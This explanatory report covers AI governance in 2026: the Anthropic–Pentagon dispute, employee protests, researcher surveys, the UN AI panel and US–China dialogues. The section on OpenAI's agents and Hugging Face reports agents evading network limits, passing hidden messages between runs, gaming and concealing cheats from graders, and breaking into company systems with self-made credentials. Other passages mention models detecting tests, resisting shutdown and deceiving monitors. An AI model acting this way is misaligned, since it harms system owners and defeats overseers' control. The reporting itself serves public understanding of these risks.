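Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that he had many other vendors. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

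Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth then applied the label under two laws, although officials had previously used it only against foreign companies.

The Pentagon's spokesman had said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides were arguing less about what the military planned to do than about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to letting a supplier of critical software keep control over lawful military uses, but accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

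That is a serious objection, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. But "all lawful uses" limits the military only as far as the law does. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons either. Through its contract, Anthropic imposed a small part of the restrictions that diplomats in Geneva have failed to agree on.

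The dispute is also a test of the claim that AI experts know nothing about war. In an email in January, Amodei wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. Anthropic is well placed to judge whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, but it has no special authority on how many errors an army should accept in return for a military advantage, or on what surveillance a democracy should allow.

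### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin noted that the department could still choose a different supplier.

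On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk, and held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. The majority wrote that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

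The two opinions also describe the technology differently. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. In the best-known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see how the military used Claude. A contract clause can't make software stop mid-mission, but a tendency to refuse learned in training might, and the military would have to test for that in any company's model.

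Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work.

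The relationship between Anthropic and the government is less hostile than the lawsuits suggest. In August, according to Lin, the government was discussing collaboration on Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic joined the White House accord four days after the September ruling.

### The employee letters of 2026

Employees at rival companies sided with Anthropic. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses, and nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

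This is right if each company would prefer to refuse as long as the others do. But if a company would gain most by accepting while its competitors refuse, learning that they will refuse makes the contract more attractive. OpenAI's quick deal suggests that its management preferred to accept while others refused, whatever its staff wanted.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court. They warned that the blacklisting would make America less competitive in AI. The employees had interests of their own, since the government could treat their companies the same way. The 2015 signatories had been open about a similar interest, saying they feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against their field. Anthropic's refusal is harder to explain by self-interest. It may have improved the company's reputation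 with some customers, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

In April, Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a deal for classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the first signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that Google could not monitor the use of its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon.

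| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures at Google | About 3,000 | Over 600, later about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | About 3.5% | About 0.5% |
| Rivals' position | Amazon and Microsoft later took over the work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed the deal |

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons for the difference. Layoffs had made staff more cautious, and managers hoped that AI could replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise. Some employees did not know about the letter. Google could also point to what had happened to Anthropic when it refused.

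The protests had some effect. OpenAI's deal led customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, whereas Google's included only a statement that its technology "should not be used for" this. OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses may weaken that restriction. Even so, a company that takes over work another has refused may have to accept some limits if there is enough public scrutiny.

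### Do the signatories speak for their field?

Signatories of open letters are self-selected, and many work outside AI and robotics. In an early count, Stop Killer Robots (2015) listed 20,171 signatories to the 2015 letter, of whom 2,981 (15%) were AI or robotics researchers. The researchers included 14 current and past presidents of professional societies, which shows that the letter had support from prominent people in the field, but not whether other members of those societies agreed.

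A survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is better evidence. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. They asked each respondent about two of three kinds of military work, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

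| Work by other researchers on | Strongly opposed | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

The 2015 letter's position on weapons therefore had majority support among respondents, but a general refusal to work for the military did not. On Project Maven, 59% supported Google's decision to withdraw and 9% opposed it. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Such answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and the events of 2026 suggest that far fewer follow through, although those events involved general-purpose models on a classified network rather than a weapon.

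Only 17% of the researchers surveyed responded. In the very unlikely case that none of the others strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, the true share strongly opposed would be about 10% instead of 58%. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying signs of non-response bias, though academics were more likely to respond than people in industry. The respondents also answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, either of which could have changed researchers' minds.

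In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, but it asked about the future of AI, not about military work. The results help show how widely researchers share the concern in the extinction statement. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The worry is therefore common among researchers, though they disagree about how large the risk is.

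In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents who worked in China, the country American officials mention most often, that they left this group out when comparing trust in the US and Chinese militaries. Respondents who worked in the United States trusted the American military about half as much as the American public did, averaging 0.73 compared with 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3. Chinese researchers may have similar doubts about their own armed forces, but they have much less freedom to express them in an open letter.

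## Scientific panels that advise governments

A government can ignore an open letter more easily than an assessment it asked for. A scientific assessment is a summary of evidence that experts write for governments without prescribing policy. The experts seldom run new experiments. They read the existing research, judge its quality, and set out what scientists agree on, where they disagree and what nobody knows yet. Panel members should keep their own policy goals out of the text, unlike members of an epistemic community, who share a policy project.

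AI has two international assessments of this kind, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a new United Nations panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

### Credibility, legitimacy and the climate panel

The main difficulty is making an assessment both credible and legitimate, as Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Credibility comes from sound methods and the freedom to report things that governments would rather not hear. Legitimacy depends on whether governments feel that the assessment answers their questions and reflects conditions in their countries. Scientists stop trusting an assessment if governments control the text, but governments may not read one they had no part in.

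The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a large role in its reports. They help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists write the full report and remain responsible for judging what the evidence shows. In one 2014 summary, governments removed several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. But a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists.

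An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. AI changes too fast for either schedule. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would be more than a thousand times longer after six years. They would be three to eight times longer after one year, so an annual report also goes out of date quickly.

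### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments backed a shared review of the science and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. In May 2024 the British science ministry, DSIT, published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which states that Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for it. The first full edition, DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025 and credits the work to 100 experts, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

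Those representatives comment on drafts, and so do outside reviewers, including some from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. None of them has a veto, so the writers can finish quickly. They also publish short updates between editions. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report is weak on legitimacy. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and of Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, run its secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Governments that weren't invited to take part have little reason to regard the report as their own. Even invited governments don't always support it. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

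### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. In February 2026, it appointed 40 experts nominated by the Secretary-General to three-year terms. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. They first met in March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The Panel must write a summary report each year and can issue shorter thematic briefs at any time.

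According to Oweke, countries disagreed in the negotiations over the Panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel runs and more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely got their way. No government approves the text, and the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

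| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau that governments elect | The chair's team picks writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, and the General Assembly appoints |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts and governments | Nominated advisers and outside reviewers | The Panel's own members, with wider consultation planned after the first report |
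| Who has the last word | Governments, on the summary | The chair | The Panel |
| How often | Every six to seven years | About once a year, plus updates | Once a year, plus briefs |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed, as a compromise, letting a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. A footnote lets an objector record a disagreement without deleting anyone's finding, which the consensus rule in Geneva doesn't allow. The Assembly did not adopt the idea.

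The resolution also limits the Panel to "the non-military domain". The Panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological weapons. This limit probably made the Panel easier to create. But the diplomats who argued in September over whether a weapon must be "predictable and reliable" had no comparable scientific body to ask.

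The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, so a drone with a small image-recognition program falls outside that too.

### The report of July 2026

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most safety tests themselves and choose which results governments see. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and in laboratory experiments some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions.

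Much of the report concerns who has AI and whom it serves. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable models. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test AI in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a translation program turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

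The members also reported benefits, most of them conditional. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave only guided hints improved them by 127%. On a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice. The guided hints reduced this problem.

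The report's main idea about uncertainty is the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act now must rely on thin evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, it may arrive too late. The Panel took this idea from the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. Bengio leads both the Panel and the Safety Report, and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf belongs to the Panel and is listed in the Safety Report's Second Key Update. A warning that appears in both reports therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent findings.

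The Panel concluded that research doesn't yet give a clear answer on AI's effect on jobs, or on whether savings on single tasks add up to growth in whole economies. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity differ by a factor of about ten. The Panel also couldn't draw confident conclusions on other matters, including the misuse of biology by non-state groups, AI's environmental impact and the effectiveness of existing rules.

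The Panel was vaguer about the worst dangers. It wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. The IPCC handles this with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe that precisely, but the Panel could have reported how much its 40 members' own estimates differed. Ministers would then have known whether the statement reflected a shared worry or an average of opposite views.

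Working quickly also led to errors in the report. According to the body, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that hadn't existed in 1940. The executive summary changed this to "over 60% of jobs", gave the year as 1945 and left out the United States. The report also puts the growth in Firefox's monthly security fixes, from between 20 and 30 to 423, at 1,000%, though it is at least 1,300%. Neither mistake affects a main conclusion. But a line-by-line review would probably have caught the first one, and an official who quoted the summary would be making a claim about the world's jobs that the evidence doesn't support.

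### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that agents might not follow instructions. Some of OpenAI's agents had already stopped following them. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what these agents did between May and July, while OpenAI was training and testing agents on hacking tasks. No person directed their individual steps. The agents got around limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated the system that graded them and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's.

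Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of it. Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test the same day, another internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

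OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found evidence against their own agents on 20 July, and the company claimed responsibility on 21 July. It later conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

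The Panel published its first thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's admission. It drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research group METR and wider research. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

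The Panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one, which it called the default, is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide their actions. Training rewards a system for a high score, and the system may learn to get that score without doing the task ("reward hacking") or to interfere with the scoring itself ("reward tampering").

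The evidence for the first reading is very strong, since well-separated test systems would have stopped most of this. The evidence for the second is mixed. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to attempts to complete their cybersecurity evaluations, and a program told to break into computers hasn't invented a goal by doing so. The concealment is harder to explain that way, because hiding a cheat from the grader only helps the agent's score. So the incident is good evidence that training can produce deceptive shortcuts, and weaker evidence that it produces lasting aims that an agent would carry into other work.

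The brief gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to stop more capable ones. The Panel was less careful in its press release, where it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at one company can't establish that, and busy officials are more likely to read the press release than the brief.

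Its most useful point for diplomats is about incident reports. AI failures can cross borders, and no company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. The Panel therefore described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, presenting these approaches as options rather than recommendations. The Panel's first report illustrates the problem, because in June the evidence its members needed was on OpenAI's servers.

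### Objections to the Panel

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to a count by the Council on Foreign Relations that would not include anyone at a Chinese or Russian firm. Without company researchers, the Panel would know less about frontier models. These four can't outvote the other 36, but a single specialist can settle the wording of a technical passage. As UN "experts on mission", members have promised to take no instructions from any government or other source, but a member could keep that promise and still own shares in a company whose products the Panel describes.

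In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked for published declarations of interests, which the preliminary report did not contain. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. The preliminary report named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Published declarations would let outsiders judge how much such ties matter.

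Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution "out of political expediency". For the climate and biodiversity panels, all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The AI resolution included no procedure for writing such rules. This let the Panel start quickly, but readers can't tell how its 40 members settled disagreements.

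The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's mandate also requires it to document disagreement. They are right, at least about the risks of advanced AI, where the report never shows who disagrees or why. They overstate their case when they call the treatment of everyday harms thin, since the report has whole sections on human rights and on culture and child safety. Their complaint about priorities looks stronger since September. The Panel had mentioned the environment, child safety and governance instruments as subjects for briefs, but the first brief it published was about loss of control. The incident is enough to explain that choice, but the Panel has not published a method for choosing topics.

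Bengio said that policy advice would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). But the Panel's report does contain some policy advice. The Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. The second suggestion may be sensible, but the UN created the Panel, and a UN office coordinates its secretariat.

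The United States objects to the Panel itself. The General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The usual reply is that the Panel can't regulate anyone. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. That answers the objection, though the Panel's reports feed political talks that could one day lead to rules. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do similar work, but neither has a standing mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI.

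American opposition has hurt the Panel less than expected. The September brief depended far more on OpenAI's published disclosures than on the US government's approval. A company that chose not to disclose such information would be a more serious obstacle, because the Panel has no power to demand it.

### What governments did with the report

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, academics and campaigners. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave the Panel one hour to present its report, which had been published five days earlier.

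The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September. Governments didn't vote on the report or negotiate a response. The summary reflects one of the Panel's arguments, that the divide between countries is about the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone".

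Governments taking up capacity-building is weak evidence of influence, because they wanted it anyway. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. A better sign of influence would be governments taking up something they had not asked for. In a later expert discussion, some participants thought this had begun, since the report had extended the UN's conversation from capacity-building into safety and security. Other participants found the Geneva talks abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

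The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report should be ready for it. The new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to set up both the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments still differed after Geneva on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, so they may reach few common understandings.

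The Panel's members serve until early 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further session. Unless the General Assembly renews that mandate, the Panel will have to write its 2028 report with no Dialogue session at which to present it.

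## Unofficial talks between scientists of rival states

The UN panel reports in public to 193 governments, so it is a poor place for American and Chinese experts to explore what their countries might concede to each other. Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, let them do this with a view to what officials may later agree. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term in 1981, along with "Track I" for official diplomacy. Track II talks on AI are mostly between the United States and China, and like the Pugwash conferences, they rely on experts to take ideas back to their own countries.

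### From a private meeting to a minister's desk

If an official mentions a possible concession, the other side may treat it as an offer. A professor can mention the same concession without committing anyone, and a government that dislikes the idea can ignore it. Organisers therefore keep the meetings private. They usually let participants repeat what they heard, but not name the speaker.

Participants also need words that mean the same thing to both sides. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An agreement on AI *anquan* could cover malfunctioning models, foreign hackers or politically unwelcome chatbot answers, and each government could sign with a different meaning in mind. A joint glossary can prevent this misunderstanding.

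Once participants understand each other, they draft proposals that both governments might accept, and each team briefs its own officials. Outsiders can often read the proposals but rarely learn what happened at the briefings, where any influence would occur.

A government agreement that resembles an expert proposal is therefore only weak evidence that the experts had an effect. The case would be much stronger if:

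- the experts proposed the rule before either government supported it;
- the official text contained unusual details from the experts' draft;
- records showed who passed the proposal to which officials;
- a government accepted something it had earlier refused.

Unusual details in a rule are the best evidence that a dialogue influenced the governments that adopted it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a dialogue did or did not influence two governments. If the governments would adopt a popular rule 80% of the time without the dialogue's influence and 90% of the time with it, seeing them adopt the rule should raise that person's belief in the influence only from 50% to 53%. If they would adopt an odd detail 2% of the time without the influence and 20% of the time with it, seeing them adopt that detail should raise the belief from 50% to 91%.

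### The scientists' joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists and governance specialists, mainly from China, North America and Europe. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University. Many Track II groups publish little, but IDAIS issued a joint statement after each of its first four meetings.

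| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | AI developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments should fund safety research in the same proportion |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines on self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception; registration of large training runs |
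| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, including incident reports; proof of safety before release of the most capable models; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and investment in AI that is safe by design |

The requests became more useful to regulators over time. A company can reach a spending target by relabelling ordinary research as safety work, whereas compliance with a duty to report incidents is harder to fake. No leading developer has publicly committed to the one-third target, and no government requires it. The Beijing statement had a clearer effect on other campaigners. Its line against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval closely resembles an example that the Global Call for AI Red Lines used eighteen months later.

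The participants chose to attend a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI, so their agreement about those dangers is not surprising. Their statements show that leading researchers in both countries can describe a danger in the same words. But the statements are poor evidence of what most researchers in either country think, and even poorer evidence of what the governments will accept.

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, with support from the Singaporean government, to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. They included staff of leading American AI companies and researchers from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into three areas: assessing what a system can do and what harm it might cause, developing systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and controlling systems after release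 by monitoring them and stepping in when necessary.

The document calls this approach "defence in depth", because each layer should catch failures that the others miss. If testing and monitoring each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. But a model that can tell when someone is testing it may also be good at deceiving a monitor, and then far more than one in a hundred would get through.

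The Singapore Consensus also identifies work that rivals could share out of self-interest, much as competing aircraft makers gain from knowing why planes crash. It was easier to agree on than the IDAIS requests because it didn't require anyone to stop doing anything, and it included no common budget.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that the two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The dialogue continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. The teams have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms.

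The members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are mainly security specialists, whereas computer scientists lead the IDAIS meetings. Some of the dialogue's leaders had held senior government posts. John Allen, who headed Brookings when the talks began, is a retired Marine general, and Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua centre, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Such people know whom to brief, but they are also used to defending their country's position, so an outsider can't treat them as neutral scientists.

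Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues that the dialogue has continued without mutual trust because both governments see that AI could lead to unintended escalation and so share an interest in keeping it going. It also argues that such talks help because participants can explore problems before governments have settled their positions.

The dates support part of this account, though the organisers have an obvious interest in it. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first formal discussion of AI. No second round followed under President Biden, but the unofficial dialogue continued. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) recounts that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch intergovernmental talks. By then, both countries already had specialists who knew the other side's arguments.

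Some of the dialogue's work is public. Members of both delegations contributed to a collection that includes *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings. In the second week of September 2026, she and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published more specific proposals. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes them.

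### Four proposals for avoiding a war by accident

Jiang proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that command them. The proposal would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. A general could still order such an attack under this rule, which is meant to prevent attacks that nobody ordered, for example because a program malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions.

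Nuclear command systems deserve special treatment because a country that loses contact with its missiles may fear that an enemy is about to destroy them, and so have a reason to fire first. But the victim of a cyberattack can't tell whether a person or a program started it. Sisson's rule would therefore guide a careful government's own forces better than it would reassure its rivals.

Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", the disputed phrase from the weapons talks in Geneva. Without one, both governments could promise human control while allowing very different amounts of autonomy.

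Finally, Jiang called for a military hotline for AI incidents. In Jiang's scenario, one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. If each program took ten seconds to respond, the two would make 360 moves in an hour. One government could use the hotline to tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

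### What the governments agreed

The first of these ideas was already partly government policy. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not a treaty and doesn't mention verification. It also does not rule out using AI to supply the information on which a president decides. If a warning system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but based on false information. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called the statement an important point of agreement, while noting signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

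In September 2026, the United States and China established an official AI dialogue, alongside the channel for AI incidents and the promise of faster work on military crisis communications. China's commerce ministry said the first session had taken place during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

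After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader promise in two different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would raise doubts about a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically. The second would change little, since leaders already order major operations. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

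| Proposal of September 2026 | Closest government step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | A binding text, and limits on AI in warning systems |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on nuclear command | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Any mention of such attacks |
| Shared definition of human control | None | The definition |
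| Military hotline for AI incidents | Incident channel, plus work on military crisis communications | Public thresholds, deadlines and named contacts |

### The exchange due in November

The two governments described the timing of their next meeting slightly differently. The White House promised an "exchange" *by* November 2026, while the Chinese State Council said it would be *in* November, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

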